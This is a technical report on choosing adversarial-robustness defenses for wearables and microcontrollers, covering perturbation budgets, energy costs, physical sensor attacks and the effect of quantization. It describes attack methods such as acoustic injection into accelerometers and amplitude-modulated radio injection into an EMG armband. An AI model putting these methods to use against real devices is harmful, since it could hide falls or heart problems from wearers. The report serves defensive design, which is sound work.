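# Choosing robustness defenses for edge and wearable devices under compute constraints

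## What can a wearable or edge device afford, and what are the three kinds of defense?

Many wearables and other small devices run machine-learning models on the data they collect without using a server, which is called edge inference. A wristband can infer from motion readings whether the wearer is walking or sitting, a medical patch can monitor a heart trace, and a doorbell camera can detect people. *HARENA* (Burzer, King et al., 2026) gives the usual reasons for edge inference in human activity recognition, the task of inferring what a person is doing from sensor data. Connections are not always available, radio transmission uses a lot of energy, and raw sensor data exposes the wearer's private life. The drawback is that the model and any defense a designer adds must fit the memory, speed and battery of a very small computer.

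An attacker can make an on-device model err by deliberately making a small change to its input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Many defenses exist, and the computation they add when the model runs ranges from none to thousands of extra runs per input. Few were originally developed for small devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 on the security of on-device models. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers did. Designers therefore have to borrow defenses from larger machines and work out what resources they would need on a small device.

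### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

A simple model might sort motion windows into "walking" and "sitting" using 50 accelerometer readings along one axis, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity. It multiplies each reading by a weight of either +0.2 or −0.2, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "walking" if the score is above zero and "sitting" otherwise. Suppose a window of real walking scores 0.25 and is classified correctly. An attacker then shifts every reading by 0.03 g, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.006, so all 50 lower it by 0.3. The score falls to −0.05, and the model outputs "sitting".

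Random noise of the same size would almost never do this, because with random signs most of the shifts cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. In the attack, every change pushes the score the same way, so the effect grows with the number of readings even though no single reading changes much. Close to a given input, neural networks often behave roughly like a simple sum. An attacker can use the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input value) to find which way to push each reading.

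A claim about robustness needs a perturbation budget, the largest alteration the attacker is assumed to make. Write δ for the list of changes to the readings. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, which is 0.03 g in the example;
- the ℓ2 norm is the overall size, √(Σδᵢ²), which is 0.03 × √50, or about 0.21 g.

Two defenses with the same stated budget of 0.1 may offer very different protection if one budget is measured in the ℓ∞ norm and the other in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 g lets the attacker change every reading by up to 0.03 g. Over 50 readings, an ℓ2 budget of about 0.21 g allows that attack too, as well as a single spike of 0.21 g. For n readings, the ℓ2 norm is at least the ℓ∞ norm and at most √n times it. So a guarantee that holds up to an ℓ2 size of r covers attackers who change every reading only if each change is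 at most r/√n. With three axes and 150 readings in total, that limit is about r/12.

Units also cause confusion. Training pipelines commonly rescale each sensor channel by its mean and standard deviation, as Burzer and colleagues do, so a budget of 0.1 after rescaling means a tenth of a standard deviation. Its value in g depends on the sensor and on how the people in the training data moved.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on a deployed model's inputs as evasion attacks and groups attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. NIST's definition includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defense. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box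 attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box analysis mainly as a worst-case test. White-box results are worth insisting on even for a wristband, because a defense that depends on the attacker's ignorance stops working once someone extracts the firmware.

This report uses three accuracy figures, which can be illustrated by testing a model on 100 motion windows with a fixed attack budget. The model classifies 90 unaltered windows correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The testers then attack every window with the best methods they have, and the model still classifies 70 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 70%. For 55 windows, there is a proof that the correct answer cannot change within the budget, so certified accuracy is 55%. The true worst-case accuracy is between 55% and 70%. A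 stronger attack might lower the upper figure, and a better proof technique might raise the lower one. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that depends on the testers' skill, which readers can easily miss when a paper reports it alone. NIST raises the same problem for the whole field, noting that many mitigations are empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and may fail against the next attack technique.

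### What the hardware allows

Edge hardware falls roughly into three classes. Most simple wearables use a microcontroller, a small, cheap, low-power processor with kilobytes of working memory. Phones and smartwatches use phone-class processors, which run a full operating system and have gigabytes of working memory. An edge accelerator is a chip specialized for fast neural-network arithmetic, usually paired with an ordinary processor in a camera or robot.

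There are good recent measurements for microcontrollers and phone-class devices. Burzer and colleagues ran 16 neural architectures and three classical methods for activity recognition on a phone, a watch and a microcontroller, using input shapes from 29 datasets. The table gives the average time two of the networks take to classify one 3-second window. LITEWAY-Light is a very small recent design with about 5,400 parameters, and CNN-HAR is a 2015 convolutional network with about 217,000.

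| Hardware | Working memory | LITEWAY-Light | CNN-HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (Nordic nRF5340, 128 MHz) | 512 KB, plus 1 MB flash | 373 ms | 2,554 ms, on the 17 datasets where it fits |
| Watch (Samsung Galaxy Watch5 Pro) | 1.5 GB | 12.8 ms | 131 ms |
| Phone (Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra) | 12 GB | 1.95 ms | 13.6 ms |

The microcontroller drew between 24.9 and 30.1 milliwatts during inference, regardless of the model, so the energy per run is about 28 milliwatts multiplied by the running time. The benchmark has no energy figures for the phone and the watch, whose processors typically draw from a few hundred milliwatts to several watts under load. It also doesn't include an accelerator. Google rates its Coral Edge TPU, an older but familiar accelerator, at 4 trillion operations per second for about 2 watts, with roughly 8 MB of on-chip memory. The chip uses very little energy per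 operation, but it draws about 70 times as much power as the microcontroller, so it suits a camera with a power supply better than a wristband.

Burzer and colleagues conclude that a designer can simply choose the most accurate model for a phone or watch. The choice is harder on a microcontroller, where only 9 of the 19 methods finished processing one window before the next arrived. Storage was the most common obstacle. Among the combinations of model and 3-second dataset that did not fit, 181 exceeded the flash memory and only 39 exceeded the working memory. A defense that needs several different networks is therefore limited by flash memory, while one that runs the same network many times needs hardly any extra storage but takes more time and energy.

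The measurements also support counting a defense's compute in forward passes (runs of the model on one input) rather than arithmetic operations. On the microcontroller, multiply-and-add operations per second varied by a factor of 13 between architectures, so a running time estimated from a paper's operation count can be badly wrong. Ten passes of a given model take very close to ten times as long as one pass.

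The benchmark's microcontroller resource figures are for quantized models, which store and compute with low-precision numbers (here 8-bit integers), but its recognition scores are for the full-precision versions. Whether quantization changes robustness is discussed later. Recognition was far from perfect even without an attack, and the score dropped by a median of 15 points on people the model had not seen in training. If a defense reduces clean accuracy by a few more points, that loss comes on top of this drop, so accuracy on new users will be well below what a developer sees on familiar test subjects.

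### Three kinds of defense

A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a given input, no alteration within the stated budget can change the model's answer. The certified radius is the largest alteration size for which the proof holds. The proof does not show that the answer was right, so certified accuracy counts only windows that are both correctly classified and proved. Methods differ in when they do most of their computation. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote, so the device does extra computation on every inference. Other methods do most of the work during training and in calculations that a developer can run in advance on a workstation.

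An implicit defense tries to make a model robust through its training, its design or the preparation of its input, but it doesn't prove that the model is robust or flag attacks. In adversarial training, the standard example, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. Training takes much longer, but the finished network has the same size and speed, so the wristband does no extra computation. Filtering the input before classification is also an implicit defense, though it adds a little computation for every window.

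Detection-based defenses leave the model unchanged and add a check that runs on every input and flags suspicious ones. When an input is flagged, the device can discard the window, ask the wearer, or use more computation to get a second opinion. Some checks require a lot of computation themselves. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) puts the overhead of a well-known detector called feature squeezing at three to four times, because that detector relies on four models. The paper proposes a competing defense with less overhead, which runs the processor below its normal voltage, but its figure for feature squeezing is consistent with four passes taking about four times as much computation as one.

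"Implicit" is not a standardized label, and other papers group defenses differently. The undervolting paper separates hardening the network from transforming its input, both of which count as implicit here, and treats detection as its own category. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, places detectors under "Guard" and puts adversarial training and certified methods together under "Design". That grouping is useful for seeing which part of the system a defense modifies, but it hides the distinction that matters most to a designer with a small battery, since an adversarially trained model may need no extra computation to run while a certified one may need a great deal. Comparing what the defenses do is therefore more reliable than comparing the headings they appear under.

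Some evidence suggests that implicit defenses suit the smallest devices. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a 2024 survey of machine learning on microcontrollers by Huckelberry and colleagues found that adversarial training is viable on them but heavier countermeasures are computationally infeasible. However, the heavier countermeasures listed in the survey are masking, obfuscation and encrypted communication, which guard against other threats, so whether a microcontroller can run a certified defense still has to be calculated.

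### The wristband example and the cost formula

The rest of this reference uses one imaginary wristband for such calculations. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a measured product. It classifies one 2.5-second motion window at a time, without overlap, which makes 34,560 windows a day. A forward pass takes 10 ms and 0.2 millijoules (mJ). The battery holds 100 mAh at 3.7 volts, or 1,332 joules. The daily energy for inference is

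energy per day = windows per day × passes per window × energy per pass.

With one pass per window, the model uses 34,560 × 1 × 0.2 mJ = 6.9 joules, about 0.5% of the battery's energy. This excludes the energy used by the sensor, radio and screen.

If the designer allows robust inference 5% of the battery per day, or 66.6 joules, the formula gives a limit of nine passes per window, including the original one. The passes must also finish before the next window arrives, but 2.5 seconds is enough for 250 passes of 10 ms, so energy is the tighter limit. Even if inference used the entire battery every day, the wristband could run only 192 passes per window, because a processor running continuously at 20 milliwatts drains this battery in about 18.5 hours. On a device with mains power, time would be the main limit.

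The imaginary wristband also needs fairly little computing time and energy. The closest real comparison in the measurements by Burzer and colleagues is a smartwatch dataset with six sensor channels and 18 activities. The table below applies their microcontroller time and energy figures for 2-second windows to the wristband's schedule and battery. The score is macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections and weights every activity equally. It was measured on people absent from the training data.

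| Model | Score | Time per pass | Energy per pass | Share of battery per day, one pass per window | Passes within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary wristband | – | 10 ms | 0.2 mJ | 0.5% | 9 |
| LITEWAY-Light | 54.4% | 33 ms | 0.84 mJ | 2.2% | 2 |
| TinierHAR | 59.4% | 89 ms | 2.49 mJ | 6.5% | 0 |
| TinyHAR | 61.4% | 225 ms | 6.40 mJ | 17% | 0 |
| CNN-HAR | 61.4% | 666 ms | 18.8 mJ | 49% | 0 |

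The neural model that used the least energy in the benchmark was LITEWAY-Light on a three-channel phone dataset. It took 20.3 ms and 0.51 mJ, still two and a half times the wristband's energy. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are not neural networks, reached the wristband's level, with averages of 0.15 to 0.20 mJ, but on the smartwatch data the forest was too large for the flash memory. So the multiples calculated for the wristband also apply to real devices, but its absolute figures are somewhat optimistic. A real band running TinierHAR would exceed a 5% allowance even without a defense.

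A defense can run more passes on some windows than on others. Suppose a detector adds the equivalent of a tenth of a pass to every window and raises an alarm on 1% of them, and each alarm triggers 20 extra passes. The average is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.3 passes, or 9 joules a day, well within the allowance. The time limit has to hold for the worst window, which takes 21.1 passes or 211 ms, and here it does. But the average assumes that alarms stay rare. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which aim to waste a system's time and power, as a separate category, and an attacker who could set off this alarm on every window would raise daily energy use to 146 joules, 11% of the battery.

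## Which attacks on a wearable's model are realistic?

An attacker who wants to fool the wristband's model has to change the readings that reach it. A sensor turns the body's movement into a voltage and then into numbers, and a set of wires called a bus carries the numbers to the processor, where the model classifies them. A radio link then sends the result to a phone. An attacker needs different access at each point.

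| Point | Access needed | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Wearing or handling the device | Real movement or pulse, within what a body or a prop can produce |
| Sensor | A loudspeaker or radio transmitter nearby | The readings, by adding a tone, an offset or a repeating pattern |
| Bus | An opened device and a probe on its wires | Any single reading |
| Processor | Malicious firmware or a tampered chip | Readings, intermediate values or the answer itself |
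| Radio link | Broken pairing or encryption | The answer, or the readings if the model runs on the phone |
| Phone | Malware | The same as on the radio link, plus whatever the wearer sees |

### From the body to the phone

People have poor control over some of the signals their bodies produce. In *PPG as a Bridge* (2026), a study of wearables that recognize their owner by pulse, participants tried to match an experimenter's heart rate by breathing deeply or exercising lightly, but the difference between the two heart rates did not shrink significantly. Imitating the signal with a device may work better. *HHK* (2026), a paper on making encryption keys from pulse signals, cites a 2025 attack by Wang and colleagues that uses liquid crystal to imitate a heartbeat in front of a light-based sensor. But this attack replaces the wearer's pulse entirely, and most defenses are designed for much smaller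 changes.

Sensors also respond to things they were not built to measure. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) catalogued these weaknesses and their physical causes in *SoK*. An accelerometer chip contains a tiny moving part with a natural frequency, and sound near that frequency shakes it. The vibration is much faster than any human movement, but sampling can make it look slower. A sensor that takes 50 readings a second would record a 5,001 Hz vibration as a 1 Hz one if its filters let the vibration through, because 5,001 is one more than a multiple of 50. That false reading would fall within the frequency range of walking, which is about 1 to 2 Hz.

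IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* describes a research group that used sound to spell "WALNUT" in a graph of accelerometer output. The group also used an off-the-shelf speaker to make a Fitbit log 2,100 steps in 40 minutes. In another test, a phone's accelerometer was fooled by a video playing on the same phone, with the right frequency in its soundtrack. An attacker can therefore control an accelerometer without touching it. However, a regular oscillation is enough to fool a step counter, and changing a network's output from "fall" to "sitting" with a small alteration takes a particular waveform at the right moment.

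Radio waves can enter a wearable through its wiring. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) demonstrates an attack on an armband that recognizes hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. The armband's unshielded circuit strip acts as an antenna, and its amplifier is slightly nonlinear, so the output contains a small term proportional to the square of the input. Xie's transmitter sends a 433 MHz wave whose amplitude follows 1 + k·m(t), where m(t) is the waveform the attacker wants to inject. Squaring that amplitude gives 1 + 2k·m(t) plus a smaller term, so a copy of m(t) appears in the muscle readings.

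Xie reports that a 1-milliwatt transmitter one meter away cut accuracy on seven gestures from 97.8% to 58.3%. At three meters, accuracy was above 85%. Even with full knowledge of the model, the attacker could produce a chosen wrong gesture only 25.6% of the time. Timing was a major difficulty because a distant attacker doesn't know when a muscle will contract, so Xie designed signal patterns that work without being synchronized to the wearer.

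An attacker with access to the data bus or the processor can set individual readings, as most published attacks assume. But an attacker who can rewrite the firmware doesn't need an adversarial example, because they can simply make the device output "sitting" all day. Reading firmware is much easier than rewriting it on the victim's device, because an attacker can extract it from an identical wristband. Xiao and colleagues note that most studies of sensor attacks assume this kind of preparation.

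An attacker who breaks the radio link can alter the model's input only if raw readings travel over that link, as they do when a phone runs the model or a chest strap sends readings to a hub. When the model runs on the wristband, the attacker can forge its output directly.

### What the headline figures measure

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, reports three results on how vulnerable wearables are, all of which need some explanation. A simple attack cut activity-recognition accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4%. Attacks transferred from one sensor to another between 0% and 80% of the time. Physical attacks on WiFi and radar sensing succeeded 70–97% of the time, but nobody had validated one on worn motion sensors.

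The accuracy figure comes from *Adar* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2019), which used accelerometer and gyroscope (rotation sensor) recordings of 30 people doing six activities, sampled 50 times a second and cut into 2.56-second windows. According to Sah's account of *Adar*, the deep network classified 561 numbers computed from each window rather than the raw signal, and the white-box attack altered those numbers directly. An attacker would need access to the inside of the processor to do that, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any real movement.

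Sah and Ghasemzadeh also attacked a convolutional network that reads the raw signal. *Adar* reports that its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 16.8%, about what guessing among six activities would achieve. This result is a better guide to a wristband, though the attack was still digital.

The transfer range comes from Sah and Ghasemzadeh's *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), which they later developed into *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024). Transfer matters to an attacker who cannot extract the victim's model and must build adversarial examples on a substitute. The 2020 study tested four kinds of transfer on accelerometer data from three datasets. The table gives the success rates on the target model.

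| Transfer between | Any wrong answer | A chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Types of model trained on the same data | up to 90% | up to 77% |
| Groups of people | high on two datasets, lower on the third | low |
| Body locations: wrist to chest | over 90% | up to 80% |
| Body locations: chest to ankle | 0–40% | about 0% |
| Body locations: ankle to wrist | up to 98% | about 0% |
| Datasets: phone at the waist to multi-sensor | up to 40% | 0% |
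| Datasets: daily life to phone at the waist | up to 83% | under 12% |

The 0–80% range is therefore for attacks that aim at a chosen wrong answer. The study used only accelerometers, so it did not test transfer from an accelerometer to a gyroscope. Its budgets were also very large. It scaled the data to run from −1 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1 to 0.9 per reading in the raw-signal tests. If the original readings ran from −2 to +2 g, that would be 0.2 to 1.8 g, compared with 0.03 g in the earlier walking example. In the first of the dataset tests, attacks that counted any wrong answer as a success worked at most 40% of the time at the largest budget and 0.2% at the smallest. These results are historical evidence that transfer happens, but a discreet attacker would probably succeed less often.

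The 70–97% range for physical attacks combines different kinds of results. The lower end comes from a WiFi gesture attack. The upper end is the accuracy with which cheap reflective tags manipulated a radar's distance estimate, which is not an activity-recognition result. Neither sensor is worn. Xie's armband attack suggests that radio interference can affect worn devices, but it concerns muscle signals, so it does not fill the gap in the evidence for motion sensors.

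*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* also scored the realism of each paper's assumed attacker from 1 to 3. A score of 1 means an unconstrained digital attack, 2 means a digital attack that respects physical limits, and 3 means a physical demonstration. The average score was 1.7.

### What physical limits do to an attack

WiFi sensing gives a more controlled test of how much realism matters. A receiver infers what people are doing from how their bodies disturb radio signals, without a wearable. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) attacked five kinds of model on two activity-recognition datasets, one from a laboratory and one from real homes and offices. They ran each attack twice with the same budgets. The attack could alter every value independently in the first run, but in the second its changes had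 to be smooth over time, spread over neighboring frequencies and consistent across antennas, as a real radio disturbance would be.

| Average attack success | Laboratory data | Real-world data |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, unconstrained | 53.5% | 75.4% |
| White-box, constrained | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Transferred from another model, unconstrained | 8.8% | 14.4% |
| Transferred from another model, constrained | 3.5% | 5.0% |
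| One pattern for all inputs, unconstrained | 59.1% | 72.3% |
| One pattern for all inputs, constrained | 30.3% | 20.5% |

The rows for a single shared pattern use one fairly large alteration budget, about 32% of the signal's ℓ2 size. The other rows average over budgets from 1% to 56%, so the shared pattern only looks stronger than the tailored white-box attack. It is still the most worrying of these attacks for a real system, because an attacker can compute it in advance and broadcast it.

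The constraints also made attacks take longer to compute. For one model on the real-world data, the time to create each adversarial example rose from 11.5 to 47.3 ms, and the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%.

These reductions may somewhat overstate the models' robustness. In a separate test of recognizing who was present, average attack success on the real-world data rose from 2.2% to 5.4% under the constraints. A perfect attack could not do better with fewer options, so the search must have missed some attacks. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also inserted all alterations digitally, after the receiver had processed the signal, and describe their constraints as a stand-in for a real transmission.

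Physical limits may reduce attack success less for motion signals than for WiFi sensing. The 2026 survey reports that digital attacks on temporal systems succeed 85–98% of the time without physical limits and 75–92% with them. Pialla and colleagues, whose work it reviews, found that smooth alterations of time series succeed about as often as spiky ones and are harder to detect. A designer therefore shouldn't expect the large drop seen in WiFi sensing to carry over to a wristband.

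### Why an image-style budget fits sensor signals badly

The usual perturbation budgets come from image research, where every pixel has the same scale and a small change to each is hard to see. These assumptions fail for sensor readings in several ways.

An accelerometer measures acceleration in g and a gyroscope measures rotation in degrees per second, so a single ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 would permit a noticeable change in one and a negligible change in the other. Rescaling each channel, as described earlier, removes this mismatch. The sensor's range also limits an attack, since an accelerometer set to ±2 g cannot output 2.5 g even if the budget allows it.

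Timing shifts are a worse problem. Suppose walking produces a 2 Hz wave with an amplitude of 0.3 g, and the sensor takes 50 readings a second. A delay of one reading, or 20 ms, changes individual readings by up to 2 × 0.3 × sin(π × 2 × 0.02), about 0.075 g. Over 50 readings, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 0.38 g. The budgets in the earlier walking example were 0.03 g per reading and 0.21 g in ℓ2, so this harmless delay is well outside both. Even a valid certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.21 g would not cover it.

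Channels also change together. If the strap slips and the wristband tilts by 5 degrees, an axis that was horizontal picks up sin 5° of gravity, or 0.087 g, in every reading. That offset is nearly three times the ℓ∞ budget, but the correct label is still "walking". CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of workshop slides, lists changed orientation, poor calibration, mismatched sampling and delays among the natural disturbances that deployed sensors face. A designer has reason to test for these even without an attacker.

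The norms also permit changes that a body or nearby transmitter is unlikely to produce, such as neighboring readings that jump up and down independently or accelerometer readings that contradict the gyroscope's. An input window from the armband has 52 readings from each of eight electrodes, or 416 in all. An ordinary budget lets an attacker change each of the 416 separately, whereas Xie's method assumes that the radio wave disturbs all eight electrodes alike.

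Another measure, dynamic time warping, stretches and compresses one signal in time to align it with another before comparing them. Belkhouja and colleagues, also covered in the survey, argue that it suits time series better than ordinary distance. It would handle the 20 ms delay well, but it could be misleading for a heart trace, because the spacing between beats is part of the diagnosis and warping can make an irregular rhythm look close to a regular one. The right measure therefore depends on which changes leave the correct answer unchanged, and that differs between a step counter and a heart monitor.

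### Do wearables need these defenses?

A skeptic would argue that an attacker with enough access to craft an adversarial example usually has an easier option. Someone who controls the firmware can forge the model's output, someone who can handle the device can switch it off, and a wearer who wants undeserved fitness rewards can shake the wristband. According to SC Media's *Researchers hack Fitbits and other IoT devices using sound*, Fitbit called the sound attack "simply a way to game the system" and said it did not compromise user data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh acknowledge in their 2020 study that access control might prevent most attacks, but they argue that designers should not rely on attacks being rare.

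The argument for defenses is that attacks can cause serious harm without being noticed. A device that stops working is easy to notice, but one that misses a fall while otherwise working normally is not. The 2026 survey warns that hiding falls could delay help and that false alarms could lead caregivers to ignore real ones. Hiding a fall is also easier than the low success rates for forcing a specific wrong answer suggest, because any answer other than "fall" keeps the alarm silent. A missed arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) could be just as serious.

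A weakness discovered after sale may also stay for the life of the device, because updating a microcontroller often requires room for new firmware beside the old, and models already take up much of its flash memory.

The skeptics are right that a robust model doesn't help against attackers who already control the processor, because they can overwrite its answer. Their case is weaker for attackers who can reach only the readings, through sound, radio interference or a compromised external sensor. For a motion-sensing wristband, that threat is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and the attacker would have to stay close and keep the attack running until the wearer fell. This justifies low-compute defenses on a fall detector and very little defense on a step counter. A medical patch that sends raw readings to a phone needs a secure link first, because without one an attacker can replace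 the whole heart trace, and a model that resists small alterations will not detect the replacement.

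## Does shrinking a model to fit the device change its robustness?

Designers nearly always shrink a model before putting it on a microcontroller, usually by quantization, which replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers ("float" below) with 8-bit integers. Some designers also prune the model, removing the weights that contribute least. If either step made a model harder to fool, a fall detector would gain protection without using more energy. Newer evidence suggests that quantized models are about as easy to fool as the originals. Early tests suggested they were harder to fool, but many of the attacks in those tests now appear to have been badly suited to quantized models.

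### What rounding does to a small alteration

An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. To store a real value r, the software needs a scale S, which is the size of one step, and a zero point Z, which is the integer that stands for zero. It then computes

q = round(r / S) + Z,

and converts back with r ≈ S × (q − Z).

Suppose the readings on a vertical axis, which include gravity, run from −1 g to almost 3 g. Dividing 4 g among 256 integers gives a step of 1/64 g, or about 0.0156 g, and a zero point of −64 maps −1 g to −128. A reading of 0.300 g is 19.2 steps, which rounds to 19, so the device stores −45, which converts back to 19/64 g, or about 0.297 g.

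If an attacker adds 0.004 g, the reading becomes 19.46 steps, which still rounds to 19, so the stored value doesn't change. If the attacker adds 0.005 g instead, the reading becomes 19.52 steps and rounds to 20. The stored value then changes by a whole step, about three times what the attacker added.

Over many readings, these two effects roughly cancel. An alteration of 0.005 g is 32% of a step, so it moves about 32% of the readings by a full step and doesn't change the rest. In the 50-reading walking classifier described earlier, about 16 readings would each move by 0.0156 g, lowering the score by 16 × 0.2 × 0.0156, or about 0.05. Without rounding, the score would fall by the same amount, 50 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.05. The attack in that example used 0.03 g, nearly two steps, so rounding would barely affect it. A real network also rounds its weights and the outputs of its layers, which shifts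 the boundaries between classes slightly and makes the result harder to predict by hand.

Rounding interferes with the attacker's search. Some attacks estimate the gradient by nudging a reading up and down and watching the output. If a nudge of 0.0001 g each way stays within one rounding step, the output doesn't change and the estimated slope is zero. If the nudge straddles a rounding boundary, the stored value jumps by 0.0156 g over a distance of 0.0002 g, and the estimate is 78 times too steep. The attack then fails or searches erratically, although inputs that would fool the model still exist. This is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because standard attacks cannot compute useful gradients.

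### Why 8-bit models looked more robust

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three image models small enough for a microcontroller. One sorts tiny photos into ten classes (CIFAR-10), one decides whether a person is in view (Visual Wake Words), and one recognizes coffee plant diseases. They compared float, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of each. Quantization lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.8 points.

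Costa and Pinto used ten attacks. Six are white-box attacks that need exact gradients, which the integer versions do not provide. For these, they computed the adversarial examples on the float model and tested the quantized models on them. The other four attacks also ran directly on each version. ZOO and the Square attack use the model's confidence scores, which Costa and Pinto call a gray-box setting, though NIST uses that term for partial knowledge in general. The Boundary attack and GeoDA use only the final label. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy that remained under five of the ten attacks.

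| Attack | Computed on | Float | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | each version | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | float only | 24.7% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| Square (ℓ∞) | each version | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square (ℓ∞) | float only | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | each version | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| DeepFool | float only | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | float only | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

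The direct Square attack makes 8-bit rounding look like a better defense than it is. Adversarial examples made on the float model cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 29.9%, so harmful inputs existed that the direct attack missed. An attack should normally do at least as well when run on its actual target, but Square did far worse. ZOO did even worse than Square, failing to change a single pixel when run on the 8-bit model.

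Costa and Pinto identify this as gradient masking. They found that about 70% of the values in the float model's estimated gradients were zero, compared with 88% for the 8-bit model. Their method may have added to the effect, since they tuned each attack to break the float model and reused the same settings on the quantized versions.

They nevertheless conclude that 8-bit models are generally more robust, because inputs lie further from the boundary between classes. Their best evidence is that the Boundary attack used alterations with an average ℓ2 size of 1.38 to defeat the 8-bit model, compared with 0.19 for the float model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an attack that searches badly also produces large alterations, so their size is only an upper limit on the smallest alteration that would work.

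The DeepFool result has a similar weakness. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the float model's decision boundary, so its examples lie just past that boundary and can fail if it shifts slightly. AutoAttack's perturbations were about twice as large in ℓ2 norm, and its examples worked almost as well on the 8-bit model as on the float model.

Costa and Pinto also tested six defenses. Four change how the model is trained. Three of these are forms of adversarial training, and the fourth is defensive distillation, in which a second model learns from the softened outputs of a first. The integer models cannot be trained directly, so Costa and Pinto trained float models with each defense and then quantized them. They counted a defense as successful if accuracy fell by less than 20 points, and found that whenever a training-based defense succeeded on the float model, it also succeeded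 on the quantized ones. With the standard form of adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 model kept 69.3% accuracy against AutoAttack in float and 73.2% in 8-bit. The C&W attack with an ℓ∞ measure still reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 18.0%, though it needed alterations about two and a half times as large as on an undefended model.

A single attack isn't enough to test a model's robustness. An 8-bit model trained with defensive distillation kept 65.7% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 5.0% against C&W, and C&W needed no larger alterations to fool it than to fool an undefended model. These results suggest gradient masking.

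The other two defenses clean the input before classification. Feature squeezing, described earlier as a detector, reduces the number of color levels and smooths the image. Pixel Defend rebuilds the image with a second neural network of more than 2 million parameters, too large for the microcontrollers in the study. Feature squeezing raised the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy against AutoAttack from 9.8% to 70.6%, but accuracy on the larger coffee images reached only 14.4%. These figures are closer to a best case for the defender, because Costa and Pinto tested both cleaning methods only on adversarial examples made against undefended models. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for alterations that survive it.

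### A stronger test of 8-bit models

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked 8-bit models under fairly restrictive conditions. Their attacker has temporary physical access to the device, can replace the sensor's input with digital inputs, and sees only the model's final predictions. The attacker also has unlabeled data suited to the model's task and knows that the model is 8-bit, but doesn't know its design or weights. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 of the pixel range, the attack cut an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.30% to 38.00%, a drop of 47.30 points. The best gray-box attack in Costa and Pinto's results caused a drop of 19.70 points.

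These two drops are not directly comparable. The 19.70-point figure comes from a version of the Square attack with an ℓ2 budget, and the ℓ∞ version used a budget only about a third as large as the new attack's. The label-only Boundary attack had already cut Costa and Pinto's 8-bit model to 6.5%. So the vulnerability was visible in 2024, and the newer study mainly shows that it is much easier to exploit than the gray-box results implied.

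A better comparison is between the two versions of the model in the new study. The same attack cut the float version's accuracy from 84.80% to 40.20%, almost the same drop as in the quantized version. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance. Huckelberry and colleagues describe their attack as specific to quantized hardware, but these numbers don't support that description very well, since the attack works about equally on both versions. The older gray-box attacks, by contrast, do much worse on 8-bit models.

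This is what gradient masking would produce. An attack that does not depend on the rounded model's own gradients found harmful inputs for the rounded model at nearly the same rate as for the float model. If rounding had removed most of those inputs, this attack would also have failed.

The effect was smaller on Visual Wake Words, where the 8-bit model's accuracy fell by at most 12.70 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class model is harder to fool this way because an altered input can produce only one wrong answer. A fall detector that answers "fall" or "no fall" also has two classes, but that is weak evidence that it would benefit from the same effect, especially since the ℓ2 Square attack cut accuracy on Visual Wake Words by 26.40 points.

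Huckelberry and colleagues tested only undefended models, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Costa and Pinto's finding that adversarial training survives quantization. An adversarially trained 8-bit model might resist the new attack well or badly.

### Evidence from brain signals

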